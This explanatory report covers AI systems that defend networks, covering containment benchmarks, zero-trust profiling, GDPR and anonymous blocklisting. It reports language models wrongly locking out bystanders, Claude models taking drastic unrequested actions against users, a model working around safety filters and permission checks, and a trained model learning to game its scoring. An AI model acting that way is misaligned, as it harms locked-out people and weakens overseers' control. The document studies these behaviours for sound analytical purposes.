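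On the fifth day, the attacker used the remaining accounts to misuse Group Policy, a tool administrators use to send settings to many computers at once. The first malicious policy was meant to switch off Defender's protections. In response, Defender temporarily blocked new policies on every device the attacker could reach. About ten minutes later, the attacker created a second policy to spread ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

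The attacker encrypted no machines through the ransomware policy, but did encrypt a limited number by another route. Seven hundred devices applied the pause, and Defender protected about 97 per cent of the devices that the attacker tried to encrypt.

Microsoft calls this predictive shielding because Defender infers what an attacker will probably do next and temporarily blocks that step. An organisation could not block Group Policy permanently, since its administrators need it for ordinary work, and blocking it only once the ransomware appeared would have been too late.

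Microsoft also describes the pause as hardening, and the word fits better here than it does for a disabled account. The pause applied to every reachable device, whoever used it, so Defender did not have to predict which employee's account the attacker would use next. It would also have blocked administrators' legitimate new policies, though Microsoft does not say how many. A protective AI could often follow this example by pausing a dangerous function instead of disabling a person's account. But the pause was not enough by itself, and Defender also disrupted more than a dozen compromised accounts and devices on the same day.

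### OpenSec: finding the threat and hitting bystanders too

Defender chooses from a fixed set of responses, using detectors that Microsoft's engineers have tested for that purpose, but general-purpose language models haven't been prepared in this way. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let four such models contain threats in a simulated company and recorded what they did.

Each simulated incident, or episode, follows an attacker through five stages: sending a deceptive email, using stolen login details, moving to another machine, reading data and trying to steal it. The attacker is also a language model, but a fixed program limits it to these stages. The defending model has 15 steps. At each step it can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. Barnes scored only the actions a model carried out, not what it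 wrote about them.

The study uses these measures:

- **Containment rate** is the share of episodes in which the model contained anything at all.
- **False positive rate** is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. This differs from the usual meaning, which is the share of harmless cases that a system flags.
- **Evidence-gated action rate** is the share of containment actions before which the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target.
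- **Time to first containment** is the step at which the model first contained something.
- **Blast radius** is the number of wrong containments for each correct one.

Barnes ran 40 episodes with each model. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where the model acted | Evidence fetched first | First containment (step) | Blast radius |
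|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted. The errors were additional, wrong containments, and a blast radius of about 0.43 means roughly three of these for every seven correct ones. Barnes concludes that the models could detect attacks but lacked restraint. *PocketAgents* (2026), which presents a library of defence agents, similarly treats deciding which suspicious behaviour "may safely be escalated to enforcement" as part of the hard problem.

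Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of wrong containment, at 45 per cent of episodes, but the fourth column shows that much of this advantage came from acting less often. It acted in 25 episodes and made a mistake in 18 of them, a worse proportion than DeepSeek's. In the other 15 it investigated and submitted a report but contained nothing. The attacker reached the final stage in all 15, according to Barnes's follow-up article, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026).

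The follow-up also examines which targets the models wrongly chose. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine an attacker would typically move to next, and it blocked harmless domains whose names suggested billing or human resources. All the models began with nearly the same searches, whatever the incident. Barnes suspects that they were applying standard security procedures learned in training without checking whether the incident called for them. In a real company, blocking the personnel system's domain would shut every employee out of the system.

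Barnes also tried to train a small model to do better. It gained a point for each correct containment and lost half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but lost nothing for missing an attack. After training, it still made a wrong containment in 70 per cent of episodes. Barnes thinks the model learned to act more often and accept the capped penalty.

These results come from a narrow simulation with no real malware, and Barnes did not test human analysts for comparison. With only 40 episodes, Sonnet's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent, although its difference from GPT-5.2 is probably not due to chance. Barnes lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level used, so the 40 episodes may include repeats. The instructions listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them.

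Missed attacks carry no penalty, which affects the overall scores more than the counts in the table, but means that a model can score high while defending poorly in either direction. Every episode of the simulation also contains an attack, so OpenSec does not measure how often a model would act when there is nothing to contain, as may be the case on an ordinary day in a real company. Barnes adds that attackers can deliberately cause a defence to lock out legitimate users.

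### Do newer models show more restraint?

By February 2026 Barnes had tested four more models, and the newer Claude models did worse on the main measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a wrong containment in 92.5 per cent of episodes, about twice the rate of Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97.5 per cent. Both acted in every episode, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Sonnet 4.6's blast radius was 0.39, slightly smaller than Sonnet 4.5's. Opus 4.6's was 0.79, or nearly four wrong containments for every five correct ones.

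Sonnet 4.6 also fetched trusted evidence before 72 per cent of its containment actions, the highest share of any model. It still contained something it should have left alone in 37 of 40 episodes. A high share doesn't guarantee correct containment, because it measures only whether a model fetched evidence, not whether it drew the right conclusion.

The models might have done better with more reasoning. Barnes used default settings, under which Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no separate reasoning before answering, according to the project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026). Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the February figures are more a warning about what can go wrong than an estimate of current performance.

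*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated networks that attackers had already broken into. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged, but they were much weaker at looking for problems without an alert and at removing every trace of the intrusion. The test graded detection and planning, so it is better evidence that models leave attackers in place than that they avoid harming bystanders.

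The information a model receives can matter as much as the owner's choice of model. In one *BlueSTAR* (2026) trial, GPT-4o mini, an older, small OpenAI model, read raw security logs during a live attack on a test network. The researchers recorded its decisions without carrying them out. Of 469 actions, 18 had the right target, and 313 would have isolated the defenders' own machine. Five would have deleted the account of a server that the network's digital certificates depended on.

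The researchers then gave the same model filtered signals instead of raw logs. It took four actions in seven minutes, all correct. One attack is not enough to establish a success rate, but the difference from the raw-log result is large. It suggests that an owner may prevent more wrongful lockouts by giving a model better evidence than by telling it to be careful.

### Faster responses, but fewer attacks contained

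OpenSec has no policy in which a person checks the model's decisions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared automatic containment with human review on the same attacks. It simulates a large technology company with 200 employees and 343 managed devices, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The simulation mixes 26 types of attack with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a breakdown.

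The comparison used one simulated two-day period with 73 attacks. Earlier stages of the system had detected 39 of them. Under the first policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under the second, the language model immediately isolated an account or device if it judged the activity malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence. It closed alerts it judged harmless and sent the rest to a human.

| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
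|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks, largely because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so they do not show that the model stopped the same attack in a third of the time. The human delays were also based on assumed working hours, and a company with analysts on duty all night might respond faster.

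Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 hit harmless activity. For example, the system isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident, when losing access does the most damage. Under a stricter policy that required 95 per cent confidence, the system took 14 actions a day, of which an average of 1.3 were wrongful. That lowers the share of wrongful actions from about 12.5 to 9 per cent, still far above the 1 per cent maximum implied by Microsoft's precision figure.

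A stricter threshold helps little if the model's stated confidence is unreliable. Canale compared two Gemini models' stated confidence with their results. On a standard measure of forecasts, the faster model did no better than if it had stated 50 per cent confidence every time. Small models that Canale trained for the task stated 90 per cent confidence in every answer, so a threshold could not separate their good judgements from their bad ones.

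The wrongful share would probably be higher in a real company, because Canale's simulated one suffered 49 attacks a day, a very high number for 200 employees. If attacks were ten times rarer, harmless activity stayed the same and the other 14 daily actions had all been correct, the system would take 1.4 correct actions a day and still take 2 wrong ones. Most of the people it cut off would then have nothing to do with an attack.

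Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made Canale's small model dismiss more alerts about real attacks of kinds it had not seen in training. This happened in all six runs, whereas Barnes's attempts at training went wrong in the opposite direction. Both researchers suspect that the scoring rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training a protective AI mainly to avoid missed attacks or mainly to save analysts' time will probably distort its behaviour in a similar way.

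Limiting the model's authority worked better. In Canale's complete system, a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts, leaving Gemini 4 to judge only 25 of the 127 detected attacks. It dismissed none of them, though it dismissed four in three further simulations. Canale recommends automatic containment only in narrow cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

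### Claude models that locked out their users

In all these tests, containment was part of the model's job. Some models have also locked people out without being assigned to defend anything. In May 2025 Anthropic reported such behaviour in simulated tests of Claude Opus 4. When the model saw serious wrongdoing by its users, had command-line access and was given an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

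Anthropic also searched 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. The company thought intervening against wrongdoing might be appropriate in principle, but warned that the model could act mistakenly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. Opus 4 went beyond the job of a security detector, which checks whether a thief is using an account, by judging whether the rightful owner deserved to keep it.

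The behaviour has become less prominent, but the warning remains. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports far fewer reckless and destructive actions than with the previous version. Unprompted leaking to expose extreme wrongdoing stayed at about the level of Sonnet 4.6. That measure counts only leaks, so it does not show how often the model would lock somebody out.

For a protective AI with a limited mandate, it matters even more whether a model respects its owner's stated limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic's monitoring still caught cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, but at just under that rate,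 a protective AI that made a million decisions a day could produce nearly 100 of them daily.

In the May document, Anthropic still advised against giving its models powerful tools where they might see what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. A protective AI in a hospital could easily be in that position. It would need the power to disable accounts, and while looking for intruders it might read messages that seem to show staff falsifying patient records.

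## How much must a protective AI know about people to harden a system?

A hospital's protective AI could come across messages about falsified patient records only if it could read what staff write. Much hardening doesn't require that access. To fix a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, an AI needs the program's code and a way to test the repair. To encrypt the hospital's disks, it needs a list of disks and somewhere safe to keep the keys. Before it switches off an old service, it should check that nobody still relies on it, but a count of recent connections, without names, is enough.

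Protecting an account after someone has stolen its password is harder, because the AI then has to tell two people apart.

### Why everyone needs a profile

1. A correct password shows only that someone knows it. The nurse and the thief type the same characters.
2. The hospital therefore has to look at something else, such as the device, the place, the time, or what the person does after logging in.
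3. Few of these signs are suspicious by themselves. A login at three in the morning is odd for an accountant and ordinary for a nurse on night shifts, so the hospital has to know what is normal for each account.
4. It can learn what is normal only from records made before the theft.
5. Nobody knows in advance whose password a thief will steal, so the hospital has to keep these records for every account.

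The hospital ends up with a behavioural profile of each member of staff, which records what is normal for that person or account. If a hospital has 5,000 staff and thieves take over five accounts in a year, 4,995 of the profiles describe people no thief impersonated that year.

The hospital can avoid some of this by giving every employee a security key, a small device that proves cryptographically that it is present at the login. A thief with only the password could not log in, and the hospital would not need to know where the nurse spends her holidays. This is probably the best way to reduce how much the hospital watches its employees. But a thief may steal the key too, or take over a session after the nurse has logged in, and an employee who misuses her own access passes every login check.

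### Zero trust: judging each request

Many company networks used to trust anyone who got inside. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), compares them to an airport, where passengers go through security once and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. An intruder who gets into such a network can move from machine to machine. Under zero trust, software judges each request separately, even if it comes from inside the network.

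In the guide's design, a policy engine decides whether to grant a request, and a policy administrator then opens or closes the connection. An enforcement point between the user and the resource carries out the decision. The policy engine decides using a trust algorithm that combines five kinds of information. The table applies them to the nurse's login from abroad.

| Input | What the hospital checks that evening | What it had to store about her beforehand |
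|---|---|---|
| Access request | What she wants to open, and with which software | Nothing |
| Subject database | Her account and role, and whether the request fits her habits | Her name, role and permissions; her usual hours and places; how many records she normally opens |
| Asset database | Whether it knows the laptop and whether its software is up to date | Which devices she uses and their last known condition |
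| Resource requirements | How strict the rules are for the shift list, compared with patient records | Nothing |
| Threat intelligence | Whether her internet address has featured in recent attacks | Nothing |

The algorithm can be what Rose and colleagues call singular, treating each request in isolation, or contextual, taking the user's recent history into account. If an employee in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and one day asks for more than 100, a singular algorithm may not flag this, because the employee is allowed to open each record. A contextual one can raise an alert, but it must keep information on all users. Rose and colleagues consider the contextual version the ideal, but warn that constantly asking users to log in again makes a system hard to use.

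The algorithm may require a request to meet every condition on a list, or it may add up a score. Suppose the hospital gives 40 points for the right password, 25 for a known laptop, 20 for a usual country and 15 for a usual time of day. It requires 60 points to see the shift list and 90 to open patient records. The nurse, logging in from abroad on her own laptop at her usual time in the evening, scores 80, so she can see her shifts but not patient records. A thief who has her password and logs in from abroad at the same hour on another computer scores 55 and can see neither.

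If the hospital had kept no record of the nurse's laptop, she would also have scored 55, and the hospital would have had to admit both or refuse both. Some of the data about her therefore protects her from a false positive. An owner that collects less data may lock out more honest people unless it replaces that data with a better login method.

But the stored data also reveals a good deal about her life. To notice a login from a new country, the hospital needs a list of the countries she has logged in from before, which is a partial record of her travel. Her usual login hours suggest when she sleeps.

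NIST's later guidance includes behavioural data more routinely. Under the 2020 guide, access rules "may include" such data. The July 2022 draft of a practical handbook, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), listed the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the resource. The same passage in the next version a year later, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), also listed the user's location and consistency of behaviour.

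Rose and colleagues wrote their principles for an organisation's own staff and partners. They accept that an owner can impose only some of these principles on registered customers, and that the principles don't directly apply to a public web page. The nurse's hospital can install software on a work laptop to check its condition. Her bank and email provider usually have to infer more from the outside.

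### Profiles, fingerprints and scores

Behaviour analytics measures how far someone's actions depart from their profile. *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest* (McIntyre, 2026), a survey of decisions by European data protection authorities, describes a very simple version. A company that rented out electric scooters recorded the weight on each trip and sent a warning if it was more than 1.4 times the rider's median on earlier trips. A load of 90 kilograms is unremarkable in general, but suggests a passenger if the rider normally weighs 60. A hospital would use many more signals (Canale's simulated company joined 35 sources of logs), and joining them reveals more than each does separately. For example, door badge records and file access logs can together show how someone spent their working day.

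Continuous authentication repeats the identity check while someone is using a system. A zero trust network may do this after some time has passed, when the person requests something new, or when their activity is unusual. Some products also compare a person's typing rhythm or mouse movements with earlier samples. This can catch a thief who sits down at an unlocked computer, but it can also flag a legitimate user whose typing has changed, such as a nurse with a bandaged hand.

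Device fingerprinting identifies a device by a combination of ordinary details, such as its screen size, time zone, browser version and fonts. Suppose that 1 device in 20 has the same screen size as the nurse's laptop, 1 in 10 the same time zone, 1 in 50 the same browser version and 1 in 100 the same fonts. If these details are independent, only 1 device in a million matches on all four. Deleting her cookies, the small files that many sites leave in a browser to recognise it, does not change these details. A fingerprint can help a bank recognise her laptop and spare her extra security checks, but it can also let websites track her without her knowledge.

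Fraud scoring turns such signals into a number that estimates how risky a transaction is. In a Swedish case in the survey, a company that let customers pay by invoice sent order details to an outside fraud service, including the customer's name, email address, IP address and telephone number, and the number and value of the items. Risk factors included an IP address that belonged to an anonymising service or was shared by several accounts. Both can point to fraud, but honest people also use privacy tools and share IP addresses.

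### What European law allows

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. For security, it can often rely on its legitimate interests, without anyone's consent. The interest must be lawful, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. *Recital 49* of the regulation's preamble, reproduced by activeMind.legal, recognises network and information security as such an interest, but only where the use of data is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would normally need another, such as a legal duty to secure its systems.

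Even a bare list of visitors often counts as personal data. Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner, sued to stop German federal institutions from storing the IP addresses of visitors to their websites. The institutions kept each address with the date and time of the visit to prevent attacks and prosecute attackers. In *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of learning the visitor's name through the internet provider, even if the address changes with every connection.

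Breyer did not win on the other question. Most commentators read German law as requiring websites to delete the addresses after each visit unless they were needed for billing. The court found this too strict because it left no room to weigh the site's security against the visitor's privacy. It held that an operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its site running after a visit ends. It did not approve these logs, but left the German courts to decide the case.

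The definition of personal data also matters to companies that sell protective AI. Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse's name with a code before it sends its logs to such a company. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), a later CJEU ruling means that the logs may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify her. The European Commission proposed writing a version of this rule into the GDPR, but the EU's data protection bodies objected that it would narrow the law too much. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the member states kept the existing definition but backed a separate article on coded data. Even without her name, a detailed profile may still identify the nurse, since she may be the only one on the ward who works those nights and has a sister in that country.

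Most disputes are about whether an owner needs the data. The European Data Protection Board (2024), in draft *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR*, tells owners to ask whether a less intrusive method would work "just as effectively". An owner therefore doesn't have to accept weaker security for privacy at this stage, although the balancing test may still rule out the more intrusive method. The board also warns that firewalls, antivirus programs and spam filters can lead to large-scale, intrusive inspection of people's communications.

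The decisions that McIntyre surveyed give owners wide but limited freedom to fight fraud. One regulator accepted the Swedish company's scoring. Another found that a hotel did not need photographs of its guests to prevent fraud, because it could check surnames and room numbers. A third accepted that an online auction site could scan the ports of visitors' computers for signs of remote-control software. The site had claimed to do this only in high-risk situations but scanned everyone, and the regulator found that ordinary users would not expect the scans.

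A stricter decision concerned Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give each person a unique online identity. Worldcoin wanted to keep the codes derived from these scans even after users closed their accounts, partly to stop people banned from a service from returning under a new identity. The regulator agreed that services may sometimes ban people permanently, but objected that Worldcoin was placing every user "under general suspicion". Worldcoin could ask the connected services whether a user was banned, and had no reason to keep the code if not. The same reasoning could apply to a protective AI that keeps everyone's data to enforce bans on a few.

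Collecting less data can also lead to more blocking. One company wanted customers' phone numbers partly to call them about suspicious orders. The regulator found the numbers unnecessary because the company could protect itself by blocking those orders. Customers then don't have to hand over a number, but an honest customer may lose an order that a short call would have saved.

Another EU rule generally requires consent before a website reads information from someone's device. The member states' October position would allow cookies without consent when they keep a device secure, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Earlier that year, the campaign group EDRi (2026) asked for a security exception that bans fingerprinting, lasting identifiers and reuse of the data, and requires short retention. The ban on reuse is probably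 the most important condition, because security records can be valuable for other purposes.

### What else the records can be used for

The rule about 20 to 30 personnel records a day is meant to catch a thief, but the same count also shows how much work each clerk does. Rose and colleagues intend a contextual algorithm to catch insiders as well, such as an employee who copies confidential files before leaving for a competitor. Insiders are a real threat, and patients would want a hospital to notice one. But an AI can look for insiders only by treating the staff as possible suspects, and a manager with access to its records might also use them to see which nurses log off early.

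Detailed records of ordinary work can be unlawful in themselves, even where an employer has a good reason to keep some records. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its surveillance of employees. Amazon had not collected the data to catch intruders, so the case is not evidence that security records often end up in managers' hands.

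Scanning what people write raises a similar problem. A filter that reads every attachment to find malicious programs could, after a small change in its instructions, also find union leaflets or messages to journalists. Rose and colleagues make inspecting and logging traffic a core requirement of zero trust. Where encryption hides the content, an organisation can still record which machines communicated and when, and use machine learning to pick out suspicious patterns. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to identify the privacy risks and address them, for instance by informing users or obtaining their consent.

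The records that monitoring produces also attract attackers, so the owner has to protect them too. Rose and colleagues warn that stored traffic can show an intruder how a network works, and that access rules reveal which accounts are most valuable to steal.

Owners can also pass their records to the police. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or threat that it occasionally comes across, but not in collecting data systematically just to have something to report, unless a law requires it. A hospital whose AI discovers a break-in could give the police the intruder's address if this is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the hospital's interest in reporting it. The hospital could not normally rely on that interest to build files on staff in case one of them later committed a crime.

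### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators identified it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided against it.

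OpenAI later said it reported users only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it had seen no such risk here. The company defended its caution in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns. After the shooting, it contacted the Canadian police with what it knew.

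The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had released the shooter's name. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules on calling the police, and set up a direct contact with them. The letter still used the phrase "an imminent and credible risk", so the company seems to have promised better procedures more than a lower threshold for calling the police.

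In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that the promised reforms never came. A few days later, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covered an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

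The case for reporting is strong because OpenAI already had the information. Its staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban, and some staff saw a sign of real violence. A ban protects the service but does little for the people a user may attack elsewhere. A discreet call to the police might have led to nothing, but it would have given someone with more information a chance to look into it.

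The argument against a lower threshold is that it would affect other users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 20 are planning an attack. A detector that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the rest will also flag about 1,000 people who are planning nothing. Human reviewers can clear many of these people, but they mostly have only the same conversations to judge from, and some of the flagged users will be novelists or people in distress. The public learned about this account because of what its owner did later. Nobody has published what happened to the other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content and did not report.

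Better evidence about those users would help settle where the threshold should be. Until then, an owner who monitors conversations for abuse must expect to make such decisions. OpenAI's ban took effect only on its own service, but once its staff knew about the danger, they also had to justify staying silent. If a company had only repaired flaws in its software, it would have had nothing to tell the police.

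### Would machine-only checks make the watching harmless?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it harms nobody if only a machine sees the data, deletes it soon and processes as much of it as possible on the user's own device. Each of these safeguards removes some of the harm.

If no person reads the logs, colleagues can't gossip about the nurse's trips and a curious manager can't learn about them, but the lock on her account did not depend on a human reading anything. People also tend to step in when an alarm goes off, as they did at OpenAI, where they examined the account that automated tools had helped to find. Automation also removes a practical limit on how much an employer can watch, because a security team of five could not monitor 5,000 colleagues all day, but a language model might.

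Short retention limits what a thief, a manager or a court can later obtain. French regulators found it excessive for a car rental company to record its cars' positions every 500 metres and keep them until three years after a customer's last activity. But a profile needs some history. If the hospital deletes everything after 30 days, a nurse who visits her sister once a year will look like a stranger on every visit. A good compromise is to keep conclusions instead of raw logs, such as a note that she has used this laptop before rather than a list of each time and place. The hospital would then be less able to investigate a break-in it discovered months later.

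Owners can also store identifiers in scrambled form. McIntyre describes a music service and a photography website that kept scrambled card details or email addresses of former users to stop those users from claiming a second free trial. Regulators accepted both. Scrambling makes a stolen list less useful, but the company can still recognise anyone who comes back.

Checks on the user's device protect privacy best. A phone can compare a fingerprint with a stored copy and tell the bank only that the two match, so the bank never receives the fingerprint. This works well for confirming that the nurse is present, but less well if a thief controls the phone. A device that searches its owner's messages for forbidden content still monitors her, particularly if it reports what it finds. A single phone also cannot show that 500 accounts opened within the same hour are all sending the same message. An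 email provider has to compare accounts centrally to notice that, although cryptographic methods may let it do some of this without learning who its users are.

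## Can a service block abusers without knowing who they are?

Cryptographers have designed ways for a service to block abusers without identifying anyone. These methods suit services such as discussion forums, which usually don't need names but must keep out people who have spammed them. With such methods, a protective AI also wouldn't need to keep a behavioural profile of every user. Some services do need to identify people: a hospital has to know who is opening a patient's records, and a bank has to know whose money it is moving.

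Much of this work began with Tor, a network that hides a visitor's IP address by passing traffic through several independently run computers. Some Tor users repeatedly defaced Wikipedia pages. Administrators couldn't see the vandals' addresses, so they blocked the whole network, including its honest users.

### Nymble: splitting the knowledge between two managers

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a system in which two separate organisations each hold half of the information needed to identify a visitor. If the nurse uses Tor to visit a forum where hospital staff discuss unsafe working conditions, neither organisation can identify the nurse alone.

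1. Her computer first connects directly, without Tor, to a pseudonym manager. The manager sees her IP address and gives her a pseudonym for the day, calculated from the address and a secret key. She doesn't tell it which site she wants to visit.
2. She then connects through Tor to a second organisation, the Nymble manager, shows her pseudonym and names the forum. It gives her 288 tickets, one for each five-minute period of the day, but it cannot see her address.
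3. Before each visit, her computer downloads the forum's blocklist and checks whether she is on it. If she is, it disconnects. Otherwise it shows the forum the ticket for the current period.
4. If a visitor posts spam, the forum sends that visitor's ticket to the Nymble manager as a complaint. The manager replies with a seed, a number from which the forum can calculate the visitor's remaining tickets for that day and refuse them.
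5. At the end of the day all tickets and blocks expire, and everyone starts again.

Each period's seed is *f*(previous seed), and the number on each ticket is *g*(seed), where *f* and *g* are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If the forum complains at 8.20 in the evening, it can work out the 44 tickets left until midnight, but none of the 244 before them. It therefore can't link the visitor's earlier posts to each other.

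The pseudonym manager has the nurse's address but no record of which sites she visited. The Nymble manager's records show that a pseudonym was used to visit the forum but not whose it was, and the forum receives only posts and tickets. This protection fails if the two managers share their records. A dishonest operator of either manager could also frame the nurse by giving her the pseudonym or tickets of someone the forum has already blocked.

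With Nymble, a site can check a ticket against 500 blocked users in less than a millisecond. Its weakness is that it ties pseudonyms to IP addresses. A spammer with several addresses gets several pseudonyms, while people who share an address get the same pseudonym and are blocked together. Even if none of them spams, only one can use the shared ticket in each five-minute period. Tsang and colleagues considered alternatives to IP addresses, but email addresses are too easy to create, and Tor users would be reluctant to show a passport.

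### BLAC and SNARKBlock: removing the managers and most of the cost

In 2010 Tsang, Au and colleagues, in *BLAC*, removed the need to trust anyone with the power to unmask users. An organisation still enrols each person once, but the person's credential contains a secret number, *x*, that even this organisation never learns. At each visit the user's computer picks a random number *s* and calculates

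*t* = *H*(*s*, site)^*x*

where *H* is a function that scrambles its input. The pair (*s*, *t*) is the ticket. Nobody can feasibly work out *x* from it or tell that two tickets came from the same person.

To block someone, the site puts the ticket from the offending visit on its blocklist. Every later visitor must prove that their own secret did not produce any ticket on the list. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A blocked user cannot produce the proof, and the site learns only that some blocked person tried to connect.

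BLAC also lets a site choose its penalties. The site can block people only after, say, three offences, or remove an entry from its blacklist after a week for bad language and a month for posting copyrighted material.

The disadvantage is that each proof has to cover the whole list. With 400 entries on the list, a login took about 1.2 seconds. Tsang and colleagues estimated that an eight-core computer could handle two logins a second with 1,600 entries, which matched the rate of edits to the English Wikipedia in 2007. Blocklists can now be much longer. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in half a year, and a list of that length, at 144 bytes per entry, would make a BLAC user upload about 1.6 gigabytes at every login.

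*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) made such lists manageable. The user's computer divides the list into chunks and prepares a proof for each in advance. Old chunks seldom change, so it can reuse their proofs. At each visit, it combines the proofs into one short proof that hides the reuse, because a site could otherwise recognise a returning visitor by the repeated proofs.

Rosenberg (2024) reports in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* that, for a list of 4 million entries, the upload shrinks from 549 megabytes to about 130 kilobytes. He estimated that checking every comment on a site as busy as Reddit would cost $20 to $200 a day, when Facebook was paying a human moderator about $120 a day.

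SNARKBlock is still too slow for live chat when lists are long, and a new user has to process the entire existing list before posting. *ShadowBlock* (2025) points out that removing a single entry also forces all the remaining users to redo proofs. Correcting a false positive therefore creates work for everyone else, so a forum's operators may be tempted to leave mistakes in place. Later designs try to reduce this work. *ALPACA* (Kim, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that users can update and that stay the same size however long the list grows. *zk-promises* lets a service lower an anonymous user's reputation score, or ban the user, long after the offending post.

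### Tokens that limit everyone

All these blocklists still require someone to decide that a visitor has misbehaved. A rate limit with anonymous tokens avoids that decision by giving everyone the same allowance. The best-known version is Privacy Pass, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An issuer checks something about the user, such as whether the request comes from a genuine phone, and signs a batch of single-use tokens without seeing their final form. A website can verify the signature, but neither the site nor the issuer can trace a token to the person who received it.

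Apple has used this method since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens. Mozilla (2026), which makes the competing browser Firefox, praised the tokens' privacy and agreed that rate limits work well for websites. It objected that the tokens depend on the device's manufacturer having overall control of it, so users must accept Apple's rules about what software they can run. If many websites required such tokens, someone who had installed a different operating system on an old phone might be unable to use those sites, even without being accused of anything.

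AI agents have increased interest in these tokens. An agent that orders a pizza or buys concert tickets for its owner looks much like a bot, and Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed limiting each agent's activity while keeping its owner anonymous. A leading candidate was the anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC), which Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez designed at Apple and Cloudflare and described in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026). The user receives one credential instead of a batch of tokens. It works a fixed number of times, and nobody can link the separate uses.

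The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC in October 2025 (history of the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025) and abandoned it on 22 July 2026. The group had failed to find an attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable even against a quantum computer, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). This matters even before such computers exist, because someone could store the records now and link them later. The group is now looking for alternatives. Schlesinger and Meunier had drafted a related design at Google and Cloudflare, in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), but it was not yet a standard either.

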